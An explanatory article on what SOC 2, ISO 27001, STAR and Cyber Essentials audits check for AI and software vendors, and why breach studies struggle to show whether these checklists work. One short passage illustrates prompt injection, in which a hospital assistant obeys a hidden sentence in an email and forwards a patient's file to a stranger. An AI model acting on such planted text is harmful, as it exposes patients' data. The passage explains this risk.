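# Do voluntary security checklists make deployed AI safer?

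## What do these checklists require, and what does an auditor check?

A security checklist, or control catalogue, is a published list of safeguards, called controls, that an organisation ought to have, such as fast software patching or a second login factor. Companies that sell software, cloud computing and AI services use these lists to reassure buyers. An outside auditor usually checks the company against the list and issues a document that the company shows to customers. The two best-known documents are the SOC 2 report, from American accountancy, and the ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, from international standard-setting. Neither scheme was designed for AI, but AI vendors hold both, and standards bodies are now writing similar lists for AI.

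Customers ask most companies that sell software over the internet for a SOC 2 report during the sales process, according to *What Is SOC 2 Compliance?* (Pierce, 2026), a guide by a veteran auditor. For example, a hospital buying a service that uses an AI model to turn recorded consultations into written notes might request the report in its security questionnaire. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), which owns the scheme, lists the contents of the fuller version of the report in its *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022). The vendor describes its system, and its managers assert in writing that the description is accurate and that the controls were suitably designed and worked throughout a stated period. An independent accountant then gives an opinion on those assertions and lists the tests performed and their results.

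The hospital might learn from this that the vendor promises to close departing employees' accounts within a day, and that the accountant checked twenty-five departures and found two accounts that had stayed open for a week. It might not learn whether a capable intruder could get in, or whether the notes are accurate.

### SOC 2

SOC stands for System and Organization Controls. A SOC 2 report is different from a SOC 1 report, which covers controls relevant to a customer's financial accounts. Only a firm of certified public accountants may issue either. A SOC 2 report is an attestation, a signed statement that controls are in place, so a company is not, strictly speaking, "SOC 2 certified".

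The accountant works from AICPA's *2017 Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, Processing Integrity, Confidentiality, and Privacy* (2020). The vendor chooses which of these five categories to include, usually at least security. Processing integrity concerns whether a system handles data completely, accurately and on time.

Each criterion describes a result and lets the company decide how to achieve it. Criterion CC6.2, for instance, requires companies to remove users' credentials once their access "is no longer authorized", but sets no deadline. Many criteria also contain the phrase "to meet the entity's objectives". In a SOC 2 examination, those objectives come from the company's commitments to its customers in contracts, service agreements or public statements, so the accountant measures a company largely against its own promises. The availability category sets no minimum level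 of performance.

The AICPA prints "points of focus" beneath its criteria to suggest what a good control might include. Penetration testing, in which hired testers try to break into a system, appears only in these points, as one of several kinds of evaluation that managers might use. Accounting firms disagree about how binding the points are. Wolf & Company's *Key Updates to Trust Services Criteria for SOC 2 Reports* presents the 2022 revision, which added immediate restriction of access for dismissed remote staff, as new control requirements. AAFCPAs (2023) stresses that the criteria have not changed since 2017 and that the points are only considerations. The AICPA's own text supports the second reading, since it does not require anyone to assess every point, so a buyer cannot infer from a SOC 2 report alone that any penetration testing took place.

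Management also chooses the scope of the examination, which may be the whole company, one subsidiary, one business function or particular systems (Schoenfeld, 2020, *Are Financial Statement Audits Too Coarse?*). If the vendor depends on suppliers, the AICPA lets it use a "carve-out" method, which leaves the suppliers' controls out of the examination. The hospital's vendor could carve out both the cloud company that stores the recordings and the AI company whose model writes the notes. The hospital would then need those companies' reports as well.

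SOC 2 reports come in two types. A Type 1 report contains the auditor's opinion on the design of the controls at one date. A Type 2 report covers a period, often six to twelve months. It adds the auditor's opinion on whether the controls operated effectively, and lists each test and its result. An auditor can still give a favourable opinion when a few tests fail, so a customer who reads only the opinion can miss those failures.

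### ISO/IEC 27001

ISO/IEC 27001 is a management system standard. It requires an organisation to run a process for finding and treating risks, but leaves most of the technical choices to the organisation. Under the current edition, ISO's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2022), the organisation decides what the process will cover and how much risk it will accept. It identifies the risks to its information, estimates the likelihood and consequences of each, and ranks them. It then picks controls from any source and compares them with Annex A, a catalogue of 93 controls, to check that it has not missed any it needs.

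The organisation records the outcome in a Statement of Applicability, which lists the controls it considers necessary, why it needs them, and whether it has implemented them. The organisation must complete every part of the process, but it may omit any of the 93 Annex A controls if it gives a reason in the statement. ISO's introduction describes the standard as a means of assessing whether an organisation can meet its "own information security requirements". ISO 27001 closely resembles SOC 2 in this respect.

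A certification body issues the certificate, and its auditors follow rules of their own, which IAS, an accreditation service, summarises in *ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015 Section 9* (2021). In stage 1 the auditors read the organisation's documents and judge whether it is ready. In stage 2 they visit, interview staff, watch work in progress and look at records to check whether the management system is operating and effective. The certificate then lasts three years, with a surveillance audit at least once each calendar year and a new audit before it expires.

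The organisation must correct any major failing before it receives a certificate, but for a minor failing it needs only a plan of correction. Every audit report must include a disclaimer that the auditors worked from samples. Scope varies as widely as it does under SOC 2. Özmen, Heikkilä and Ojanen point out in *Exploring the Adoption of the International Information Security Management System Standard* that a certificate may cover a single local office or an entire corporation. The customer also sees less than in a Type 2 SOC 2 report, because a certificate states the scope and dates but doesn't list the tests and their results.

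### The Cloud Controls Matrix and Cyber Essentials

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, publishes the Cloud Controls Matrix, a catalogue for cloud computing whose fourth version has 197 controls in 17 areas. Cloud companies post their results in the association's public registry, STAR. At Level 1, a company answers a questionnaire about the matrix, and no outsider has to verify the answers. At Level 2, an outside auditor examines the company against the matrix, together with a SOC 2 examination or an ISO 27001 audit. A buyer has to check the level, because a STAR listing alone doesn't show whether an outsider has examined the company.

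The British government's Cyber Essentials is far shorter. It covers five technical areas (firewalls, secure configuration, security updates, access control and malware protection). The company answers a questionnaire, and an outside assessor reviews the answers. A higher tier, Cyber Essentials Plus, adds hands-on tests of a sample of the company's devices and systems.

### One control, four kinds of check

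When an engineer leaves a software company, somebody has to remove their access. The schemes can be compared by how far they check that a written control like this one is carried out in practice.

An auditor can start by checking that a policy exists. For example, the auditor might read a company's written policy of closing departing employees' accounts within 24 hours. Stage 1 of an ISO 27001 audit is largely this kind of document review. At STAR Level 1, customers have only the company's own statements to rely on.

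An auditor also checks a policy's design, meaning whether the procedure would achieve its aim if everyone followed it. Nobody can keep to a 24-hour limit if the personnel department tells the IT department about departures only once a month, and contractors may never appear on the personnel department's list. A Type 1 SOC 2 report goes no further than this check.

In a Type 2 examination, the auditor uses records to check whether the control operated over a period, usually by sampling from the list of everyone who left during that period and comparing each departure date with the time the account closed. Schoenfeld, who collected SOC reports from large companies, describes a similar test of staff who hold encryption keys. The auditor asked the responsible manager whether the company had documented their roles, then chose a sample of the staff and compared the systems they could reach with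 company policy. ISO 27001 auditors also sample records, at stage 2 and on their yearly visits, but they give no opinion on whether each control worked throughout the months in between.

An outcome test is a direct trial of whether a system resists attack or behaves safely. Here, someone tries to get in as the departed engineer. Her password may fail while an access key that she once created for the company's AI model still works, or a shared administrator password that nobody changed. An auditor who samples closed accounts would miss both, because neither is an account in her name. (The AICPA calls its criteria "outcome-based" in AICPA's *Mapping* (2023), a comparison with the Cloud Controls Matrix, but it is referring to objectives that management sets for itself.)

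SOC 2 and ISO 27001 allow for penetration tests but don't require one for a company to get its report or certificate. Auditors sometimes do a limited version themselves. While testing login controls, one auditor in Schoenfeld's collection watched an engineer try to log in to a machine without the right access. That is better evidence than a policy document, but it is a single attempt at a point the company already knew it had to protect. A penetration tester would also look for weaknesses the company had missed, such as a forgotten key.

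| Scheme | Policy exists | Suitable design | Operated over a period | Outcome test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type 1 | Yes | Yes, at one date | No | Not required |
| SOC 2 Type 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes, from samples | Not required |
| ISO/IEC 27001 | Yes | Yes | In part, from samples at audit visits | Not required |
| STAR Level 1 | Company's own answer | Company's own answer | No | No |
| STAR Level 2 | As in the accompanying audit | As in the accompanying audit | As in the accompanying audit | Not required |
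| Cyber Essentials | Company's own answer, with outside review | Company's own answer, with outside review | No | No |
| Cyber Essentials Plus | As above | As above | No | Yes, for some technical controls |

### In what sense the schemes are voluntary

No general law requires companies to hold any of these documents. A company decides whether to take part, proposes the scope and pays the auditor. But a company that declines can lose customers. Schoenfeld mentions customers who will not trust a supplier with their data without a SOC audit, customers whose own financial auditors need to see one, and governments that may have to demand one from vendors. The British government makes Cyber Essentials a condition of some of its contracts. A company that sells mainly to such buyers has to get the document or leave that part of the market.

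Companies don't all face the same pressure to get certified, though. Özmen and colleagues note that customers may ask suppliers for ISO 27001 certification, which typically takes 6 to 18 months and can cost more than €50,000. They checked the websites of 97 large information and communication technology firms in Finland and found that 35 held a certificate.

The best figures on SOC audits come from Schoenfeld (2024), *Cyber risk and voluntary Service Organization Control (SOC) audits*, the published version of the 2020 working paper. He determined whether each company in the mid-2019 S&P 500, an index of large American firms, received a SOC audit, and about 29% did. In the working paper, the share was 62% among information technology firms, 48% among financial firms and 8% among materials firms. He could find the answer on a website for only about 12% of the companies. He had to ask the rest,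 and some would not tell him which type of audit they had or what opinion the auditor gave. Anyone comparing audited firms with unaudited ones will have the same difficulty.

The audits are substantial. Ernst & Young's audit of Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, covered 92 controls, including encrypted data transfers and software development. Schoenfeld estimated the cost by comparing what firms with and without a SOC audit paid for audit services beyond the financial audit, allowing for size, industry and several financial measures. Firms with a SOC audit paid about $900,000 a year more, which would buy 3,000 hours of work at an assumed $300 an hour. The estimate applies to very large companies and does not separate SOC 1 from SOC 2. It is also valid only if no unmeasured difference between the two groups affects both whether firms get a SOC audit and what they pay, which Schoenfeld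 acknowledges he cannot test.

In a summary with the same title as the article, Schoenfeld reasons that an audit is worth at least its fee to the firm, provided that managers choose rationally. That seems fair, but the value may come entirely from winning contracts. The study does not measure whether audited firms suffer fewer breaches, and the working paper states explicitly that a SOC audit does not guarantee against one.

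### Two meanings of safety

An AI system that customers already use can be "safe" in two senses. Its security is sound if nobody steals, alters or disables the data, the models or the services, and its behaviour is safe if the system does not itself cause harm. A thief copying the hospital's recordings is a security failure, while the model writing down ten times the dose that the doctor mentioned is a behaviour failure. That kind of behaviour failure can happen even at a vendor that closes every departing employee's account on time.

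Some failures, such as prompt injection, involve both. An attacker places text where an AI system will read it, and the system wrongly treats that text as instructions. For example, a hospital assistant that reads incoming email might act on a hidden sentence and forward a patient's file to a stranger. This is a security incident because it exposes the hospital's data, but the attacker needed no password, and the weakness is in how the model responds to text.

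All four schemes mainly address security. SOC 2's processing integrity category comes closest to covering behaviour, since it concerns whether a system achieves its purpose without error. A vendor of AI-written notes could include that category and commit to a stated level of accuracy, which the accountant could then test. But the category is optional, and the vendor would choose the level. The AICPA is preparing changes to its criteria, and KPMG, a large audit firm, expects the changes to cover AI.

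## Why is it hard to tell whether a checklist prevents incidents?

Comparing the breach rates of firms with and without a certificate doesn't reliably show whether the certificate prevents breaches, because firms choose whether to certify. Those that do may already have been safer than the rest, or more exposed. Researchers call such an existing difference a selection effect, and it can make a useless certificate look effective or hide the benefit of one that works.

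### Two invented examples

Imagine 1,000 firms, of which 500 certify. In example A, the certificate has no effect. Half the firms are careful and have a 5% chance of a breach each year, while the other half are careless and have a 20% chance. Careful firms find it easier to pass an audit, so 400 of them certify, along with 100 careless ones.

In example B, the certificate halves a firm's risk. Half of the firms hold valuable data that attracts attackers, and they start with a 20% yearly risk. The other half start with 5%. Customers press the firms with valuable data hardest for a certificate, so 400 of those certify, along with 100 of the others.

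| Invented example | Type of firm | Certified | Not certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: no effect | Careful | 20 breaches in 400 firms | 5 in 100 |
| A: no effect | Careless | 20 in 100 | 80 in 400 |
| **A: all firms** | | **40 in 500 (8%)** | **85 in 500 (17%)** |
| B: risk halved | Attractive target | 40 in 400 | 20 in 100 |
| B: risk halved | Other | 2.5 in 100 | 20 in 400 |
| **B: all firms** | | **42.5 in 500 (8.5%)** | **40 in 500 (8%)** |

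The totals make the worthless certificate appear to cut breaches by more than half and the effective one appear slightly harmful. Comparing similar firms gives the right answers. Careful firms in example A have a 5% breach rate with or without the certificate, and attractive targets in example B have a 10% rate with it and a 20% rate without it. But real data rarely include a measure of how careful a firm is or how much attackers want what it has. Researchers adjust for what they can see, such as size and industry, and hope that this accounts for most of the difference.

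Real firms show signs of both patterns. Larger firms are attacked more. The *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), official statistics from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), found that 69% of large businesses reported a breach or attack in the past year, against 42% of the smallest. Larger firms also follow standards more. In the UK government's *Cyber security longitudinal survey* (2026), which interviews the same organisations repeatedly, 24% of large businesses say they adhere to ISO 27001, against 16% of medium-sized ones. SOC audits are far more common in technology and finance than in materials, as Schoenfeld found, and attackers single out financial firms. This resembles example B. Woods and Böhme's *SoK*, a review of attempts to measure cyber risk, shows that simple statistics can link higher security spending to more compromises, and that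 security looks much more useful once researchers account for threat and exposure.

*Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (Woods and Seymour, 2024), a review of 18 studies of security controls, includes possible evidence of the opposite bias. Among ransomware victims in one industry dataset, 69% of the organisations that used a second login factor paid the ransom, compared with 81% of those that did not. A second login factor does not help restore locked files, so the most likely explanation is that firms that use one are better run in general and have better means of recovery, as in example A.

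A government could remove this problem by choosing at random which firms to put through certification, because careful firms and attractive targets would then be split about equally between the two groups. None of the 18 studies was a randomised trial of this kind.

### Firms that improve after an attack

Cause and effect can also be reversed, because firms buy security after a breach. *The Impact of Ransomware Attacks on Security Portfolios* (Hajizada, Etgar Itzhaki and colleagues, 2026) compared 102 American organisations that had disclosed ransomware attacks in 2019 or 2020, each matched with a firm of similar size in the same industry that was not a known victim. It counted how many of five security functions, such as detecting attacks and recovering from them, each firm had products for. In 2018 the averages were nearly equal, at 1.54 functions for the future victims and 1.51 for the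 others. By 2022 they had risen to 2.42 for the victims and 1.93 for the others. Someone who saw only the 2022 figures might conclude that the products had failed, because the firms that had been attacked had more security.

British organisations behave similarly. The UK government compared the rate at which organisations gained all five Cyber Essentials controls between two interviews with the rate at which they lost them. Among organisations that had reported a harmful incident at the first interview, the rate of gaining them was 2.5 times the rate of losing them. The ratio was 1.8 for those that had reported a harmless incident and 1.1 for those that had reported none.

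The ratios for claimed adherence to Cyber Essentials, Cyber Essentials Plus and ISO 27001 were 1.6, 1.5 and 1.5, with no statistically significant difference. Firms seem to add controls after an attack more readily than they adopt standards, so reverse causation may distort studies of certificates less than studies of controls. This inference is tentative because the interviewers asked about adherence, not certificates.

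### Breaches that nobody notices or reports

Firms adopt monitoring tools, among other measures, after an attack. In the same British survey, adoptions of these tools outnumbered removals by 2.9 to 1 among firms that had suffered a harmful incident, and by 1.2 to 1 among firms that had not. A firm that starts monitoring its systems will notice attacks it used to miss, so its recorded incidents can rise even as its security improves.

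If certified firms notice more of their breaches than other firms do, this can hide the certificate's benefit. Suppose that 10% of certified firms and 15% of uncertified firms suffer a breach in a year, but the certified firms notice nine breaches in ten and the others only six in ten. Both groups will then report a rate of 9%, and the benefit won't appear in the data. The official British figures are open to this bias because, as DSIT acknowledges, they include only breaches that organisations identified and were willing to report.

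Differences in what companies disclose also distort breach counts. S&P Global (2026), a financial data company, scored 11,765 public companies from 0 to 100 on how they manage information security. Companies that disclosed at least one breach scored higher on average than companies that reported having none, and companies that didn't say either way scored lowest. This is weak evidence about security, because S&P Global bases the scores largely on public documents and gives a zero where it finds nothing relevant. A company that publishes a lot will tend both to score well and to disclose its breaches, and breach counts based on public disclosures draw on these same companies.

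### Partial scope and rare breaches

Özmen and colleagues noted that a certificate may cover a single office. A breach database usually names the whole firm, so if attackers enter through a subsidiary that no auditor visited, a researcher who matches the database against a list of certificate holders will record a breach at a certified firm. This makes a good certificate look weaker than it is. For example, if a certificate halves the risk in the part of a firm it covers, and that part accounts for half of the firm's risk, the firm's total risk falls by only a quarter.

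A fall of a quarter is hard to detect when breaches are rare. Suppose that 2% of uncertified firms and 1.5% of certified firms suffer a serious breach each year, and that the two groups are otherwise identical. Researchers usually accept a 5% chance of announcing a difference where none exists (5% significance) and want an 80% chance of finding a real one (80% power). The number of firm-years needed in each group, where one firm observed for one year is one firm-year, is then approximately

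n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two breach rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the chosen significance and power. With rates of 0.02 and 0.015, the answer is about 10,800 firm-years in each group. The researchers could then expect about 216 breaches among the uncertified firms and 162 among the certified ones. Even if exactly half of the S&P 500 held a certificate, they would have to follow the whole index for 43 years. With 500 firms in each group, followed for a single year, they would detect the difference less than one time in ten.

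The requirement depends heavily on what counts as an incident. The table applies the same formula to the rates DSIT reports for British businesses, again assuming that a certificate reduces incidents by a quarter.

| Event in the past year | Businesses affected | Firm-years needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| Any breach or attack | 43% | 315 |
| Any cyber crime | 19% | 960 |
| Cyber crime other than phishing | 3% | 7,100 |
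| Ransomware | 1% | 21,800 |

Researchers can get a statistically reliable result from a fairly small sample if they count every attack, but most of those attacks will be minor. About half of the businesses that reported a breach or attack had experienced only phishing, meaning fraudulent messages that try to trick staff, and the median cost of the most disruptive incident was £0. The samples are too small to show whether a checklist prevents the incidents that customers fear most.

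The figures in the table are also too low for a study that follows the same firms over several years, because a second year of data from one firm adds less information than data from a new firm. In the British longitudinal survey, 57% of the organisations that reported a harmful incident at their first interview reported another at the second, compared with 16% of those that had first reported none. This persistence also suggests that firms differ in lasting ways, and such differences produce selection effects.

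### The Israeli survey

Gandal, Moore and colleagues (2023), in *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, tried to overcome the problem of timing with an unusually good survey. Israel's Central Bureau of Statistics ran it in 2020 and 2021 for the National Cyber Directorate, the government's cyber security agency. Firms had to answer, and 2,020 of the 2,500 that received it did. The directorate had issued a security directive of more than 140 pages in June 2017. The study covers the 993 firms that knew of the directive. Of these, 384 said they had implemented it in full, and 609 said they had implemented it partly or not at all.

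Each firm reported which of 20 precautions it used, and the average was 15. Each also reported whether it had dealt with a cyber attack in the past 12 months, and 46% had. Gandal and colleagues measured a firm's security in two ways, by the number of precautions it used and by whether it used all six basic ones. The six were a strong password policy, prompt updates, two-factor authentication, malware detection, software that its maker still supports, and encryption.

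The study began with a simple regression, which estimated how the chance of an incident varies with precautions among firms with similar revenue, workforce, industry and internet use. Each additional precaution was associated with a 2.3 percentage point higher chance of an incident, and having all six basic ones with a 9.5 point higher chance. The study attributes this to firms adding precautions after an attack, and to firms that expect attacks adopting more of them, rather than to precautions causing attacks.

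The study separated cause from effect with an instrumental variable, a factor that changes how many precautions firms take but has no other connection with their incidents. A lottery for free security advice would be ideal. If the winners adopted two more precautions than the losers on average, and their incident rate was 4 percentage points lower, each precaution would account for a 2 point reduction. Firms that had bought security after an attack would not distort the comparison, because chance would have spread them evenly between the two groups.

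Gandal and colleagues had no lottery, so their instrument was whether a firm said it had fully implemented the directive. The directive came out at least 18 months before they began counting incidents, so firms had time to adopt precautions first. With this instrument, the relationship between precautions and incidents reverses sign.

| Measure of security | Simple regression | With the instrumental variable |
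|---|---|---|
| Each additional precaution | +0.023 (standard error 0.003) | −0.047 (0.028) |
| All six basic precautions | +0.095 (0.034) | −0.379 (0.221) |

A coefficient of −0.379 means the chance of an incident is about 38 percentage points lower. For the riskiest firms, large ones with high revenue that use e-commerce and cloud services, adopting all six basic precautions reduces the estimated chance from 80% to 42%.

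This large effect comes from quite a small difference between firms. Firms that had implemented the directive used 1.24 more precautions than otherwise similar firms and were 15.4 percentage points more likely to have all six basic ones. The published coefficients imply that they were also 5.8 points less likely to have handled an incident. The method attributes that whole 5.8-point difference to precautions, dividing it by 1.24 to get 4.7 points for each precaution and by 0.154 to get 38 points for having all six basic ones.

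The result is imprecise even if the method is right. The estimated 38-point reduction has a standard error of 22.1 points, so its 95% confidence interval runs from an 81-point fall to a 5-point rise. The reported p-value is 0.09, above the usual limit of 0.05, though the result passes a one-sided test for a reduction. The 38-point reduction also cannot apply to every firm. A firm with none of the characteristics that raise risk has a predicted risk of 26% without the six precautions, and subtracting 38 points would put it below zero.

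The estimated size of the effect also depends on how the calculation is set up, so its direction is more trustworthy than any of these numbers. An earlier version of the study, *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Cybersecurity Precautions on Incidents in Israeli Enterprises* (Gandal, Riordan and colleagues, 2022), used the same 993 firms but a different statistical model and a list of four basic precautions, including backups. It estimated that the risk of an incident fell from 94% to 70% for the highest-risk firms, and from 69% to 21% for large firms with little internet presence.

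But even the direction of the effect depends on the instrument, which is whether a firm reported that it had implemented the directive. The paper does not assume that a firm which said yes had followed all 140 pages. It treats the answer as a sign of vigilance, and argues that vigilance affects incidents only through the adoption of precautions. That is difficult to accept, because a vigilant firm may also carry out the same precautions more carefully, or employ people who question a strange email. If such habits accounted for 2 of the 5.8 points, the estimated effect of the six basic precautions would drop from 38 points to about 25.

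One reason to doubt the 38-point figure is that it credits the six basic precautions with whatever the additional precautions achieved as well. In the survey, firms with all six basic precautions had 18 of the 20 precautions on average, and the others had 13. For the riskiest firms, the estimated effect of having 18 precautions rather than 13 was a fall from 81% to 58%, or 23 points.

The raw figures also have more than one possible explanation. Among firms with all six basic precautions, 47% of those that had implemented the directive handled an incident, against 65% of those that had not. The paper's suggested explanation is that many of the firms that had not implemented the directive adopted precautions only after an attack. That is plausible, but the same difference would also appear if the firms that had implemented it were more vigilant and used their precautions better.

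Gandal and colleagues accept that the instrument is imperfect, since some firms may have implemented the directive in response to an attack. They argue that this would make precautions look less effective than they are. Detection bias should work in the same direction, because vigilant firms probably notice more attacks. Both are good reasons to think the true effect could be larger than the estimate, but neither addresses the objection about vigilance, which would make the estimate too large. The study is reasonable evidence that the positive correlation in the simple regression is misleading, and weaker evidence that precautions themselves account for the reduction.

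The study's question about incidents covered attempted attacks as well as successful ones, so a firm whose security team blocked an intruder would answer yes. Most of the incidents were not breaches in the ordinary sense, and only about a tenth of the firms that had handled one, roughly 46 in the whole sample, reported any harm. The study could not analyse harm, partly because firms find its cost hard to estimate. The fall from 80% to 42% therefore measures the chance of having to deal with an attack, whether or not it succeeds. Precautions might reduce successful attacks by more or less than that.

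Finally, the study did not compare certified with uncertified firms. Firms reported their own precautions in a government questionnaire, and no auditor checked their answers. If the six precautions do work, a certificate will reduce incidents only when it leads firms to adopt them or apply them better. A firm that already had all six before the audit gains a document to show customers but no new protection from those precautions.

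## Do firms with ISO 27001, SOC 2 or cloud certification have fewer breaches?

There is little direct evidence on whether certified firms have fewer breaches. Most research on ISO 27001 concerns why organisations adopt the standard and what stops them, according to Özmen and colleagues. The few researchers who have measured its effects on listed companies have mainly looked at share prices and profits.

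There are practical reasons for this. Share prices are public, but lists of certificate holders are hard to get. Only 18 of the 35 certified Finnish firms that Özmen and colleagues identified had put the certificate on their websites, and they could find no sign that six other firms had renewed a recent certificate. *The stock market impact of information security investments* (Malliouris and Simpson, 2019) reports that certification bodies are reluctant to share their records for competitive reasons. Researchers who do get a list still need reliable data on breaches, which firms often don't notice or disclose.

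### Share prices and profits

The usual method is an event study, which measures whether a company's shares do better or worse than expected around the date of some news. The expected return comes from the past relationship between the share and the market:

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Here β measures how strongly the share moves with the market, and α is its average return apart from market movements. Malliouris and Simpson estimate both from 252 earlier trading days.

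The paper's example is Capita, a British outsourcing company, one of whose subsidiaries renewed its Cyber Essentials certificate on 6 December 2017. The market index rose by 0.195% that day, which gave Capita an expected return of 0.039%. Its shares rose by 0.787%, so the abnormal return was 0.748%. Over six trading days, from three before the renewal to two after it, the abnormal returns added up to 4.129%. One subsidiary's renewal seems unlikely to explain such a large gain, and any other news about Capita in those six days would have affected the same figure. Event studies depend on averaging many cases so that unrelated news cancels out.

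Özmen and colleagues summarise four earlier studies of ISO 27001, by Tejay and Shoraka (2011), Hsu and colleagues (2016), Deane and colleagues (2019) and Podrecca and colleagues (2022). The table lists these studies alongside the results of Malliouris and Simpson.

| Study | Sample | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tejay and Shoraka | 32 US companies | Share price after certification | No significant effect |
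| Hsu and colleagues | 25 certified firms in Europe and the US | Stock market performance compared with uncertified firms in the same sectors | No evidence of a benefit |
| Deane and colleagues | 111 US announcements | Share price over two days | Abnormal return of +0.72% |
| Malliouris and Simpson | 74 certifications, mostly outside the US | Share price over six trading days | Abnormal return of −1.17% |
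| Podrecca and colleagues | 143 US-listed firms | Profitability, labour productivity and sales | Better performance |

Abnormal returns were negative after 70% of the certifications, so the fall that Malliouris and Simpson found was not due to a few extreme cases. They suggest that investors may have expected the certificate to cost more than it would save, and that some may have suspected the firm of hiding an earlier breach. Their sample contains more Australian and Japanese companies than American ones, which might explain why Deane and colleagues got the opposite result. Malliouris and Simpson add that the fall does not show that the controls are ineffective, or even that investors think so.

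Malliouris and Simpson's results for Cyber Essentials suggest that investors value certification when it helps a firm win business. Across 145 certifications, shares gained an average of 1.06% more than expected, although the average dropped to 0.30% once they limited the influence of extreme values. Their main explanation is that firms need the certificate to bid for some British government contracts. They also cite earlier research in which share prices rose after security investments that a firm could exploit commercially, and fell after investments meant only to improve security.

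Even a very effective certificate would barely affect a company's share price by preventing breaches. For example, a company worth £1 billion might have a 2% yearly chance of a breach that would cost it £5 million. A certificate that halved the risk would save £50,000 a year on average. At a 10% discount rate, that saving is worth £500,000 today, or 0.05% of the company's value. The 0.72% rise that Deane and colleagues found would be worth £7.2 million to this company, so most of it would have to come from something else, such as new customers. If the certificate cost more than £500,000 to obtain and maintain, the share price could fall despite the lower risk.

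The profit figures have the same limitation. Podrecca and colleagues found that sales improved particularly among international firms. We would expect this if the certificate helps firms win foreign customers, which it could do even if it didn't prevent any attacks.

### Studies closer to security

In an online survey for *Adoption of the Information Security Management System Standard ISO/IEC 27001*, Mirtsch (2023) asked 180 German organisations whether they had ever had an incident that affected the confidentiality, integrity or availability of important information. Of these organisations, 53 had adopted ISO 27001, of which 20 held a certificate and 33 followed the standard without one. Mirtsch reports the answers for all participants and for adopters, so the figures for non-adopters can be calculated by subtraction.

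| Answer | Adopted ISO 27001 (53) | Had not adopted it (127) |
|---|---|---|
| Had an incident | 16 (30%) | 28 (22%) |
| Had no incident | 18 (34%) | 72 (57%) |
| Did not know | 8 (15%) | 19 (15%) |
| Gave no answer | 11 (21%) | 8 (6%) |

Adopters reported incidents at a higher rate than other organisations. Among organisations that answered yes or no, the rates were 47% for adopters and 28% for the others. Adopters reported fewer incidents in total only because there were fewer adopters. The figures therefore do not support Mirtsch's statement that adopters had fewer breaches, which Özmen and colleagues repeat as a finding about certified organisations.

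These figures don't show that ISO 27001 causes incidents. The gap between 30% and 22% could easily be chance in a sample of this size, and the wider gap excludes more than a third of the adopters. Adopters were also more likely to have over 1,000 employees, and large organisations are attacked more often. Some of the incidents may have happened before the organisation adopted the standard, since the question set no time limit and 43% of the certified organisations had held their certificates for less than three years. The survey was also not representative, because Mirtsch recruited participants through trade associations, certification bodies and chambers of commerce.

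The survey is more informative about what a certificate adds for an organisation that already follows the standard. Adopters rated possible benefits from 1 to 5. Those with a certificate rated reduced risk of breaches at 3.8 on average, and those without one rated it at 4.1, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Certified adopters gave higher ratings for reputation (3.4 against 2.5) and sales (2.8 against 1.8), and both differences were statistically significant. These are opinions from about 40 organisations, mostly given by people with a stake in the standard, but they suggest that the certificate itself mainly brings commercial benefits and that any security benefit comes from the work of following the standard.

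Technical security bears more directly on breaches than share prices do. Øyvind Toftegaard of the Norwegian university NTNU examined it in a 2023 study of companies that run Norway's electricity grids. His analysis predicts a significant positive effect of certification for small operators, gives no clear result for medium-sized ones and indicates a negative effect for large ones. A speculative explanation is that small operators have few security procedures before they seek a certificate, while large ones already have most of them and spend their time on documentation. The result suggests that a certificate may not have the same effect on every firm, though better technical security does not always mean fewer breaches. In his doctoral thesis, Toftegaard recommends that regulators combine management requirements with technical ones and vary them with the size of the company.

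Garg and colleagues (2025) studied whether ISO 27001 certification makes a share price crash less likely after a breach, comparing American listed companies that had suffered breaches with companies that had not. They concluded that certification does not fully prevent crashes but signals good governance, which may soften the market's reaction. Certification could therefore help shareholders after a breach even if it did not make the breach less likely.

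### SOC 2 and the Cloud Controls Matrix

Schoenfeld's study of SOC audits did not compare breach rates, and a study that did would be difficult to run. Companies share SOC 2 reports privately, so researchers would have to ask each one whether it had a report, which systems the report covered and when the period began. The STAR registry would be an easier place to start because it is public and separates self-assessed companies (Level 1) from audited ones (Level 2). If similar companies at the two levels had different breach rates, the difference might show what the audit adds. Researchers would still have to account for selection effects, since companies with demanding customers are more likely to pay for Level 2.

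### Better audits of company accounts

Stronger evidence that auditors can prevent breaches comes from audits of financial statements, which American law requires of listed companies. The accounting firms that do these audits must test the information systems that produce the figures, because someone with unauthorised access could alter the transaction records. *Financial Statement Audits and Data Breaches* (Liu, 2023) examined whether better financial audits also protect other data, such as customer records, which companies often keep on connected systems.

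Liu matched a public database of breaches to listed American companies and found 1,214 breaches at 524 firms. Companies with better auditors had fewer breaches, but this may be because careful companies choose better auditors. Liu therefore looked for improvements in auditing that the companies had not chosen.

One such improvement came from inspections by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the US audit regulator. Earlier research had found that these inspections improved audits, and the PCAOB first inspected different accounting firms at different times. Liu compared the change in breach rates among clients of newly inspected auditors with the change over the same period among clients of auditors not yet inspected. For example, if the rate fell from 2.0% to 1.5% in the first group and from 2.0% to 1.9% in the second, the estimated effect of inspection would be a fall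 of 0.4 percentage points.

After an auditor's first inspection, its clients' yearly chance of a breach fell by 0.4 percentage points, or about 20%. The result is only significant at the 10% level, and most of the evidence comes from clients of small accounting firms. The fall also began in the period before the inspection, which makes it harder to attribute the whole effect to the inspection. Liu suggests that some companies already knew of weaknesses and had begun to fix them.

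Liu's other test examined whether a breach at one of an accounting firm's clients made breaches less likely at its other clients. The firm may learn what went wrong and warn the others. Liu looked only at clients in other states, to reduce the chance that companies were learning directly from a breached neighbour. Their chance of a breach fell by 0.7 percentage points, or about 40%, but the effect took at least two years to appear. Interviews in *Fortifying the nonbreached* (2025), a later study of auditors, support this explanation. Auditors who had seen a breach at one client paid more attention to security risks and used the experience when assessing others.

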